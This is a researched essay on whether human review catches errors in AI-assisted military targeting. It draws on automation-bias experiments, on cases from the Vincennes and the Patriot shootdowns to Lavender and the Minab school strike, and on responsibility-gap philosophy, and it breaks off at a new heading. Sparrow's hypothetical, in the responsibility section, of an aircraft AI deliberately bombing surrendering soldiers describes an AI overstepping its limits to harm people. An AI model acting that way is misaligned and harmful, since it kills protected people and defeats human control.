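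When the robot disagreed with them, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and in 67.3 per cent in the second, which was online and had 423. In the first experiment, 72.1 per cent of participants' initial identifications were correct, but their final accuracy was 53.8 per cent in the cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. People still changed their minds 65.1 per cent of the time when the machine's answer appeared in a plain text box, with no human face or voice.

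The participants had to rely mostly on a fading memory and got no feedback that might have exposed the robot's errors. Those who deferred to the robot had initially been less confident, at about 49 per cent in the first experiment, against 66 per cent for those who kept their own judgment. The result therefore applies best to reviewers who are already unsure, though review also matters most in those cases.

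Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, covered a much wider range of tasks by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the two alone, whether that was the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a target reviewer does.

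The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments in which an AI was 73 per cent accurate at two tasks. At identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, and people with the AI scored 90. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, and people with the AI scored 69, worse than the AI by itself. They suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

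If they are right, human review will add least to accuracy in tasks where software now outperforms people. Recognising a model of truck in a blurred image may be one such task, and a reviewer who only checks the software's label is doing that kind of work. Review should add more where people still judge better, which may include working out why a dozen people are leaving a village at dusk.

### Experiments with cadets and military personnel

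None of those experiments set out to test soldiers. In May 2025 Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time, and the civilians 18.2 per cent.

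The 8.3 per cent figure counts only cadets who changed a right answer to a wrong one. It leaves out those who had already made the same mistake as the machine, and human review is worst at catching these shared mistakes. Putting the figure into the formula therefore does not show that cadets catch more than nine machine errors in ten.

Kahn and colleagues also report that people in both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That comparison is weak because the 45 per cent appears to include everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice. Judging by the number of trials, many of those first answers were already correct.

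In a larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Israeli military personnel were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of such a system for targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

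This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes without scrutiny, but it does not show how many errors they would catch. Someone can be suspicious of a system and still approve its worst nominations while rejecting good ones, so a lower approval rate for AI than for human intelligence is compatible with a high or low *d*. Human intelligence is also not a neutral standard, since soldiers may trust it too much as well.

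*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, also found scepticism among participants, who often doubted that a machine could understand morality. None mentioned following the robot blindly, but people are not reliable judges of their own automation bias. Holbrook's participants might well have given their own reasons for changing their minds, although the robot was choosing at random.

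These findings are more consistent than they seem. People deferred most when they could barely judge for themselves and the machine sounded competent. They were warier when they faced a recognisable military decision and the civilian deaths were stated explicitly. Staff in a targeting cell face both situations, sometimes in the same hour.

### Which remedies work

Training is the first remedy armed forces try, and the cadets' results are encouraging. But they do not show that training caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, with 77 per cent correct against the civilians' 52, and took the test three years later, when AI tools were more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for several such differences but still say they cannot prove that training was responsible. If, as the earlier survey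 suggests, a little knowledge makes people defer more, a one-day introduction could leave soldiers worse off than no training, though nobody was trained in that survey either.

Explanations have a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding them made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detail closed the gap between their trust in AI and in human intelligence, and the researchers believe the detail made participants evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. But closing the gap meant approving more of the machine's proposals, which helps if those proposals are right. Ahmed and colleagues warn that long explanations can overload people, who then fall back on accepting the output.

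The content of the explanation probably matters. "Military truck: outline matches, convoy pattern matches" gives a reviewer a reason to agree, while the reviewer could check the machine's conclusion against the original video, the time of the last independent sighting and a note that no sensor has seen the passengers. None of the experiments above compared these two kinds of explanation directly.

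Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing reviewers the machine's confidence had no significant effect either, though it ought to help them spend their time on doubtful cases. In the West Point experiment, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, since well-tested systems deserve more trust. But the advice in the experiment was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the cadets were responding to a label unrelated to its accuracy. A targeting model's score has a related weakness, because it may mainly reflect how closely a truck resembles the training pictures, and a farmer's old army truck resembles them very closely.

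Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Holbrook's participants did this, with a confidence rating, and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Because every participant recorded a judgement first, the experiments cannot show whether people would have deferred even more without this step, but they do show that it is far from sufficient when people are unsure. Even if the reviewer then defers to the machine, the step leaves a record of the disagreement, which a commander could treat as a reason to wait.

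Holbrook and colleagues suggest going further, by requiring a period of deliberation or by showing advice only when the user asks for it. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals.

A second reviewer helps most when their mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. In that case, if each catches 80 per cent of wrong nominations and both must approve, only 4 of the 100 wrong nominations get through instead of 20, although about 88 correct targets are rejected instead of 45. But if the second reviewer sees the same video with the same label and a colleague's approval next to it, most of the 20 that the first reviewer missed could still get through. This is a reason to give the second reviewer different evidence and hide the first decision. The experiments by Horowitz and Kahn, Holbrook and colleagues, and Kahn and colleagues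 tested people individually, so they don't measure how much a second reviewer adds in practice.

Vaccaro and colleagues would prefer designers to divide the task and give the AI only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of their 106 experiments tested this. The results leaned in favour (*g* = 0.22), but were too few to rule out chance. In targeting, it might mean that software finds the truck and a person decides what it is without seeing any proposed label. That would lose some of the speed that armed forces buy these systems for.

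### From the laboratory to combat

Holbrook and colleagues say their task bears no resemblance to real military threat detection, and the other experiments also leave out much of the job. Participants in the West Point survey typically spent 12 minutes on it, while a targeting officer may work with one system for months, on little sleep and under enemy fire, with colleagues waiting for a decision.

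Some of these differences probably make real reviewers better than experimental ones. Real reviewers can consult lawyers and commanders, often have more than ten seconds, and have a personal stake in not killing civilians. Other differences make them worse. The advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was no better than chance, which participants could have noticed by tracking its accuracy. A fielded system that is usually right gives its users far less reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to become complacent, as seems to have happened to Katrina Manson's initially sceptical army targeter. A single-session experiment can detect early scepticism but miss later complacency, which may partly explain why the Israeli study found aversion.

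The laboratory figures are therefore poor estimates of *d* for any actual unit, but they are better evidence of what changes it. They also give good reason to reject any claim that human approval removes a fixed proportion of errors.

An armed force could measure *d* for itself by adding nominations it knows to be wrong to its reviewers' queue during exercises and counting how many they reject. It would have to repeat the test over a long deployment, because a result from the first week might not hold in the sixth month. Even then, the test would somewhat overstate how well the reviewers catch errors, because staff can only plant errors they know how to recognise, and the most dangerous nominations are those that would have fooled the staff as well.

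## What went wrong in real engagements

Armed forces rarely publish how many errors their reviewers catch, so most public evidence on human review in combat comes from engagements that killed the wrong people. Official inquiries into the shootdowns of 1988 and 2003 established much of the machines' output and the crews' actions. For Gaza and Iran, much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

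### USS *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis combat system, which merges sensor data into one picture, tracked the airliner correctly. Recordings showed it climbing in its normal air corridor at 400 to 475 miles an hour. Its transponder, which answers radar requests for identification, was sending a Mode III code, which both civil and military aircraft use.

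The crew believed an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. One operator reported a Mode II code, which would have meant a military aircraft, although Snopes notes that none of the ship's consoles showed one. The operator had probably left the identification equipment pointing at the airport after the Airbus took off, so that it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Someone else then called out falling altitudes although the system was recording a climb. The pilots' silence seemed to confirm the threat. The crew had called them four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one, but never on the air traffic control frequencies the pilots were most likely to answer.

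The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:17 and the warnings began at 10:19, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*. The ship fired at 10:24, killing all 290 people on the airliner. Its captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide whether to shoot after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

The first official account repeated the crew's mistakes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Iran Air Flight 655 had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry contradicted all of these claims, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, concluded that Aegis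 had worked as designed and that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected. He did not blame the captain or crew, and the defense secretary approved his findings and withdrew an administrative censure.

"Human error" is a fair but incomplete description of this case. The ship's large displays did not show altitude, so an operator had to compare successive numbers on a small screen to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The data were correct, but a frightened operator could easily misread them in this form.

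### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado jet was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile based on its flight profile and its failure to answer an identification signal. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* explains that the programmed criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The Tornado matched them when it began its descent. Its identification equipment had probably lost power, and the same failure seems to have disabled the cockpit warning light, so the airmen did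 not know anything was wrong.

The battery's crew believed a missile was heading toward them. The Tornado was about 16 miles away, or one minute's flying time, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The crew fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Main and Williams.

Caplin (2004), the defence minister who announced the British inquiry's findings, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defence rules of engagement and that no single cause was to blame. The inquiry also criticised the classification criteria, the firing doctrine and the crew's training. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode". This meant it was working without its full communications equipment, which had not arrived. Patriot was not an autonomous weapon in this case, because the crew decided to fire. But without the full equipment, they lacked a wider view of the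 airspace and had to check the software's conclusion against the radar track it was based on.

Ten days later, two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, later concluded that the battery had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. The two aircraft were mistaken for different types of missile, so the Tornado's faulty identification equipment cannot explain both shootdowns.

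Broad criteria have a military purpose, since a battery that waits for a perfect match may not survive an attack by an unfamiliar missile. But how broad they should be depends on what is in the sky. Suppose 20,000 friendly flights pass a group of batteries and one in 10,000 looks like a missile to the software, which raises two false alarms. Crews can reasonably trust an alarm if the enemy also fires 200 missiles, but if it fires none, every alarm is false, even though the software classifies 99.99 per cent of friendly aircraft correctly. In 2003 many coalition aircraft were flying over Kuwait, and the British inquiry concluded that the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

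### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is reportedly a decision-support system that the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it on 3 April 2024. He wrote in *Lavender* (2024) that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects with little human oversight. Nover cites the *Guardian*'s figure of 37,000 potential targets in *Israel's lethal AI*.

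The people using the system reportedly knew that it made mistakes. According to the passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), it erred in about 10 per cent of cases and occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militants. Officers nonetheless had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why it had chosen someone.

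One source said he and his colleagues normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male. At that rate, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in 26 eight-hour shifts.

A check that only confirms the target is male would catch very few errors, because it would pass a man who shares a militant's name or now uses a militant's old phone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 marked people are wrong targets, and 2 of those 100 are women. The reviewer would reject the two women and approve the other 98, so the share of wrong targets among those approved would be 9.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without the check.

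Nobody has published a reliable count of the people who died because of Lavender's errors. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, but that would be an estimate of people wrongly marked. Some of them may never have been attacked, while strikes on correctly identified militants also killed their families and neighbours. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If they are right, many civilians died because the army had decided to accept such losses, and a perfectly accurate system would not have saved them.

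No public inquiry has tested these claims. They rest on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identifies only by initials. Anonymity protects the officers, who could face prosecution for talking, but it keeps outsiders from checking what each of them did or whether their experience was typical. The *Guardian*'s report provides only limited confirmation because +972 shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

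The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed, but it disputed how the system had been described. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military said the computer-generated data were only advisory and people still made the key decisions. It told the *Guardian* that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives who could be attacked, and that the military did not use AI to identify terrorists.

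In both accounts, a person makes the final decision, but the accounts differ on how much that person had to examine first. The military has not released the records that could settle this. The experiments in *Black Box Warfare* found Israeli personnel wary of AI recommendations, but this does not refute Abraham's sources, because an officer may doubt a system in an experiment and still follow a unit policy of accepting its lists.

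### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The claim that a language model identified 1,000 targets in a day comes from an early March 2026 *Washington Post* report, which cited three people familiar with Maven. The article, reprinted in The News as *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), reported that US forces had used their most advanced AI yet to strike 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of that system.

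Later accounts merged two different figures. The summary in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* credits Maven and Claude with finding and prioritising 1,000 targets. But according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*, the *Post* reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets and that US forces had struck about 1,000. Defense One (2026) adds that Claude was only one component of Maven. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes Claude's role as ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes, neither of which requires it to find targets.

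Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that AI systems had helped staff process huge amounts of data quickly. He said people made the final decisions on what to attack and when.

The best-documented error of the campaign happened on its first day, 28 February, when two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The most detailed account of the cause is Bloomberg's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), published in the Los Angeles Times and based on information from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation.

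According to those officials, the main military intelligence database still classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Staff put it into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound, but walls and separate entrances had divided the two by about 2017. A 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

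Some Central Command staff believed Maven would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but they could not explain why they expected this. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had been at fault.

Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Striking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds on average, which CSIS puts at ten times the pace possible before Maven. Planners had started work before the war, so that average is not the time anyone spent on the school. But the officials said the order for an overwhelming opening assault had left less time to finalise targets.

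The strike killed 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Other counts range from just over 150 deaths to 175.

Cooper linked the strike to US forces in testimony to the House of Representatives in May, but by late November the Pentagon had not published its findings. A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were reasonable grounds to hold the United States responsible. It found that US forces had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's sources said the building's classification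 was outdated. Both accounts could be true, but they would call for different checks. A current satellite image might have revealed a school, while only fresh intelligence could have shown whether the commander was there.

#### What is known about AI's part in the deaths

The public record establishes that Central Command used AI in the campaign and that US forces very probably hit the school. Unnamed officials say that the school's record passed through Maven and that staff relied too much on the software. Their account is credible because they took part in the investigation, but outsiders cannot check it until the report is published.

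There is no public evidence that Claude proposed the school as a target, ranked it or wrote a legal justification for attacking it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the reporting also does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack. *Military Times* cites an accuracy of roughly 60 per cent for Maven in identifying objects, but this is barely relevant to Minab unless image recognition labelled the building. Bloomberg's sources blame an old database entry.

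Former military officials told the news site Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame for the strike. Outdated records can lead to deadly mistakes without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the military's databases did not show the embassy's current address. But this defence of Maven is too simple, because someone might have used the hours it saved to look at a recent photograph. If staff also believed that the software was checking the records, they had less reason to check for themselves.

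It is unclear whether a slower process would have saved the school. Before the war the Pentagon had cut several of its civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have raised doubts.

### Where the errors began

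| Case | The machine's part | The people's part | Settings, staffing and orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Tracked the airliner correctly, but displayed its altitude poorly | Reported a dive and a military code | A gun battle; an airport shared with the air force |
| Tornado | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Accepted the classification and fired | Broad criteria, generic training, missing communications equipment |
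| F/A-18 | Tracked a jet that the battery took for a ballistic missile | Engaged it | Public evidence is thin |
| Lavender, as reported | Marked the wrong person in about 10 per cent of cases | Checked little beyond the target's sex | Blanket approval of the lists; high limits on civilian deaths |
| Minab, as officials describe it | Carried a false record forward without flagging it | Left the record uncorrected and expected software to catch it | Compressed schedule, unconnected databases, few civilian-harm staff |

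The Tornado is the clearest case of a false classification that began with a machine, though the software was applying criteria that people had written. Lavender's reported mistakes also began with software, but commanders reportedly knew about them and accepted them. At Minab the false information came from people, and the software helped a strike follow quickly.

These differences matter because a remedy for one case could make another worse. Greater trust in the machine might have saved the passengers of Iran Air 655, but the Tornado's crew died because the Patriot crew trusted theirs. A general instruction to trust software more, or to trust it less, would therefore do little good. Evidence from another source could have helped in both cases. The captain of the frigate *Sides*, near the *Vincennes*, had judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and a link to the wider air picture might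 have shown the Patriot crew a friendly aircraft on its way home.

The reason for the hurry also differed. A crew facing a missile one minute away has only that minute to act, whatever their commanders would prefer. A school does not move, and a junior militant asleep at home will usually stay there long enough for a review of more than 20 seconds. In Gaza and Minab, commanders created most of the time pressure by deciding how many targets to attack and how soon. They may have had good military reasons, since the US plan aimed to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. But the shortage of time for review was then part of the plan, and more careful reviewers could have only partly compensated for it.

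### The engagements nobody investigates

All of these cases became known because something went badly wrong or because someone disclosed them. They are good evidence of how human-machine teams can fail, but they cannot show how often the teams fail or whether people would do better without the software.

A list of accidents can make AI look dangerous even when teams using it make fewer errors per strike. Suppose teams using AI carry out 13,000 strikes and hit the wrong target in 13, while teams without AI carry out 1,000 and hit the wrong target in 5. AI was involved in 13 of the 18 accidents, but the teams using it had an error rate of 0.1 per cent, against 0.5 per cent for the others. The 13,000 is roughly the number of targets that US forces struck in the Iran war, but the error counts are invented because nobody has published real ones.

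Prevented errors are even harder to count. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who remembered a representative of Patriot's manufacturer running in and shouting "Don't shoot!" No aircraft was shot down, so there was no accident to investigate, and the story remains an anecdote. Since Minab, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. That may be true, but outsiders cannot tell how many anomalies it found or whether any would have led to a strike.

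Selection can also hide failures. Governments found it hard to ignore attacks that hit an airliner carrying 290 people, two allied aircrew or a school full of children. Investigators may never learn of a strike that kills one misidentified man in his home, especially if the attacking force records him as a militant. A military's error statistics are also unlikely to include attacks it denies making. The UN mission also attributed a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd, Iran, to the United States, but Central Command had said in March that it launched no strikes into the city that day.

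Reporters and investigators overlook both safe use and unnoticed mistakes, and there is no good way to tell which they miss more often. To estimate an error rate, an armed force would have to count its target nominations, rejections and strikes, then investigate a random sample of the strikes, including those that seemed to go well.

Congress is considering a narrower measure, a House committee's bill that would require the Pentagon to give the committee its Minab report within 30 days of completing it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. In October, the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on.

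## Who is responsible when a human-machine team causes harm

An inquiry can establish how a team came to attack a truck or a school without settling whether anyone deserves blame for it. Philosophers have argued about this since at least 2004, mostly over whether some machines can cause deaths for which nobody is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that this is true of learning machines in general, with examples from office lifts to a robot dog. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes a similar argument about war.

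1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew enough about what they were doing and had control over it.
2. When a machine learns or picks its own targets, its developer, its operator and the commander each lack the knowledge or the control.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the machine itself.
4. A just war requires that someone can answer for the people killed in it.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical. Matthias, who doesn't discuss just war, thinks society cannot do without machines that learn and will have to change its moral practices and laws to deal with the responsibility gap.

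### Control and foresight

Matthias starts from how people already assign responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer explains in the manual what a machine will do, and an operator who follows the manual takes over control, and therefore responsibility, from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because nobody expects a candle to explode. Sometimes no one is at fault, as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely driven Mars rover in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. Society treats that loss as an accident and bears the cost.

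Suppose the rover learns. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose a route that ends in a hole. The technician didn't tell it to go there, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the rover's choice depended on pictures it had collected on Mars. On this view, neither person had enough control to deserve blame.

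But people often deserve blame for harm they could not control at the time. A driver who falls asleep cannot control the crash, but did choose to set off tired. Filler argues similarly about commanders in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*. The law requires commanders to foresee, within reason, what their weapons will do, and has never required the weapons to have intentions. Commanders who cannot foresee this should not use the weapon, and those who authorise it anyway are culpable.

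Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that a manufacturer may be at fault for selling a learning lift without warning of its dangers, but treats that as separate from responsibility for any particular failure. He also doubts that statistics help, since someone who knows that 97 per cent of lifts perform well still can't predict which lift will fail. In the same way, a commander may know that 2 per cent of a weapon's attacks will hit the wrong vehicle but have no way of knowing that a particular attack will.

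The distinction is sound, but it matters less in war than in an office block. An artillery officer doesn't know exactly where each shell will land either. People judge the decision to fire by what the officer knew about the spread of the shells and any village nearby. If they judge the release of an autonomous weapon the same way, the officer who releases it is responsible for taking the risk, though not for choosing the victim.

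### What developers, operators and commanders lack

Matthias describes how developers lose control over their systems as programming methods change. In a conventional program, someone wrote every line and can find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read, so its developers can only test it from outside. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, may continue while the system is in use. The system then makes errors as part of learning, and earlier test results may no longer apply. An operator cannot make up for the developers' loss of control if the machine has better information or acts too fast to follow.

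Sparrow adds that developers who openly state a weapon's limits pass responsibility to whoever decides to use it. If the weapon is truly autonomous, he thinks blaming its developers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Commanders seem the natural people to blame when an artillery shell drifts off course, but blaming them becomes less fair the more a weapon chooses its own targets.

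How much of this applies to current weapons is debatable. Sparrow's main example is an aircraft whose AI deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. The AI has not malfunctioned or mistaken the soldiers for anyone else. He conceded in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. And if a target-recognition model doesn't keep learning after delivery, developers can at least test the version soldiers will use and measure how often its labels are wrong, even if they can't explain them.

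A responsibility gap can also arise without such an advanced weapon. Sparrow considers a fighter pilot who relies on software to mark other aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is still responsible if a mark is wrong. Someone approving target nominations in Maven is in a similar position. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that a gap can appear even if the machines don't learn. Companies and government departments have long caused harms to which many people contributed a little, each with an excuse. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. AI adds contributors and makes it harder to see what each did.

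### Why not blame the machine?

Sparrow considers what trying a robot for war crimes would involve. Holding someone responsible means treating them as an appropriate target for punishment, and punishment has to make the offender suffer. A court could dock a robot's wages, restrain it or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. Such a robot would be a moral person, so its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending a machine.

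Few people on either side of the debate want to blame the machine. Neither a machine nor a company can suffer, but fining a company works because it changes what its owners and managers do. Engineers can and should retrain a model after a bad strike, but retraining only repairs the model and gives the victims' families nobody to hold to account.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, raises a more serious objection, that Sparrow's argument presupposes something incoherent. One way to put the problem is that the argument treats the machine in two incompatible ways. If the weapon really makes decisions, it is hard to see why it isn't responsible for them. If it doesn't, the decisions belong to the people who built and used it, and there is no responsibility gap.

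One possible reply is Sparrow's comparison of these weapons to child soldiers. A twelve-year-old with a rifle makes real choices that no commander fully controls, but is too young to be responsible for them. An agent can therefore make real choices without being responsible for them. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, thinks the comparison makes military AI look more unpredictable than any lawful weapon could be. The example also partly works against Sparrow, since most people would blame the adult who armed the child. Sparrow could answer that the adult is to blame for arming the child but not for each killing. This is the same distinction between running a risk and choosing a victim that applied to the artillery officer.

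### Does a just war need someone to blame?

Sparrow gives several reasons for thinking so. Accepting responsibility for killing an enemy is the minimum respect a soldier can show, and without it we treat enemies "like vermin". Relatives are entitled to know who killed someone and why. The rules on whom soldiers may attack also depend on there being an identifiable person who can break them. If nobody could prosecute war crimes, there would probably be more of them.

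War already involves deaths that are nobody's fault. Sparrow accepts this, but treats such accidents as regrettable exceptions. He objects to a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the people it kills.

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills two civilians in every hundred strikes and human crews kill five, but someone can be blamed only when a crew is used. Insisting on crews so that someone could be blamed would kill three more civilians per hundred strikes. Filler, who believes commanders remain responsible in any case, similarly argues that a commander who rejects a more precise AI system in favour of a less discriminating human process accepts avoidable harm in order to feel morally safe.

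Defenders of Sparrow can reply that respect for the dead does not depend on numbers, and that if nobody is answerable for the two deaths, nobody has much reason to reduce them to one. They can add that the figures are invented, and that there is no good public evidence that AI makes strikes safer for civilians. Still, if such evidence appeared, a complete ban on these grounds would be hard to defend. The argument would then better support a weaker demand that armed forces use such weapons only if someone has agreed to explain the results and put right what went wrong.

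### Four kinds of gap

People want more than blame after a wrongful death. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide the responsibility gap into four types, and the table applies them to targeting.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | Everyone who contributed to the strike has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own reasons to others | An officer cannot tell a colleague why the truck looked military |
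| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A ministry relies on a private firm's software that outsiders cannot examine |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware, able and motivated enough to prevent harm | Staff assume that the software will catch outdated records |

Closing one gap may leave the others open. A court could convict the commander who approved the attack on the truck, and the passengers' relatives might still never learn why the software labelled it military. Or a ministry could publish a full and honest report that finds nobody at fault. The officials' account suggests a gap in active responsibility at Minab before the strike, when staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence. The gap in public accountability came afterwards, while the Pentagon had not published its findings.

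Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for considering only culpability and then finding the problem insoluble. They are equally critical of "deflationists", who think AI raises nothing new, and of anyone who expects a single technical or legal fix. Explainable software might help an officer account for a decision, but it would not make a ministry publish anything. Strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay whether or not it was at fault, could compensate a family without anyone establishing who acted wrongly.

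The culpability gap also causes practical problems. People who can always find a legitimate excuse have less reason to take care. Victims are also less likely to receive compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

### Tracking and tracing

One response to people losing control over machines is to define the kind of control that would keep them responsible. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions for this control as design requirements. The "tracking" condition requires a system to be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the "tracing" condition, the outcome must always be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

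Both conditions come from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose theory of responsibility is based on what they called guidance control. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) summarises the theory as saying that a responsible person acts through a process that is their own and responds to reasons. A pianist whose fingers play from habit meets this standard, because she would stop if someone screamed. Control in this sense doesn't require conscious attention to every movement, so a person can in principle keep it when a task is automated.

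The families in the truck would have given the commander an overriding reason not to attack it. But the software responded to the truck's outline and the pattern of its journeys, and no sensor registered the people under the canvas. The system could not track the reason that mattered most, and adding an approval button would not have helped. A weapon that attacks only warships in closed waters comes closer to meeting the condition, because few of the facts that would make an attack wrong can arise there.

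In Longo's reading, tracing requires at least one responsible person or institution to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have and their own part in producing them. A log of who pressed what doesn't meet this condition, nor does the signature of an officer who doesn't know how the system fails. Filler similarly argues that an audit trail shows how a system reached its output, but a person still has to answer for the result. He adds that logs can make this easier, since a frightened gunner's reasoning leaves no record.

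Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven call their conditions necessary, so a system could meet both and still not be under adequate control. An engineer, a commander and a military lawyer may also have different reasons, and the conditions don't settle whose reasons the system should track. If one well-informed official in a distant test centre is enough to meet the tracing condition, a commander in the field could remain ignorant.

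### The moral crumple zone

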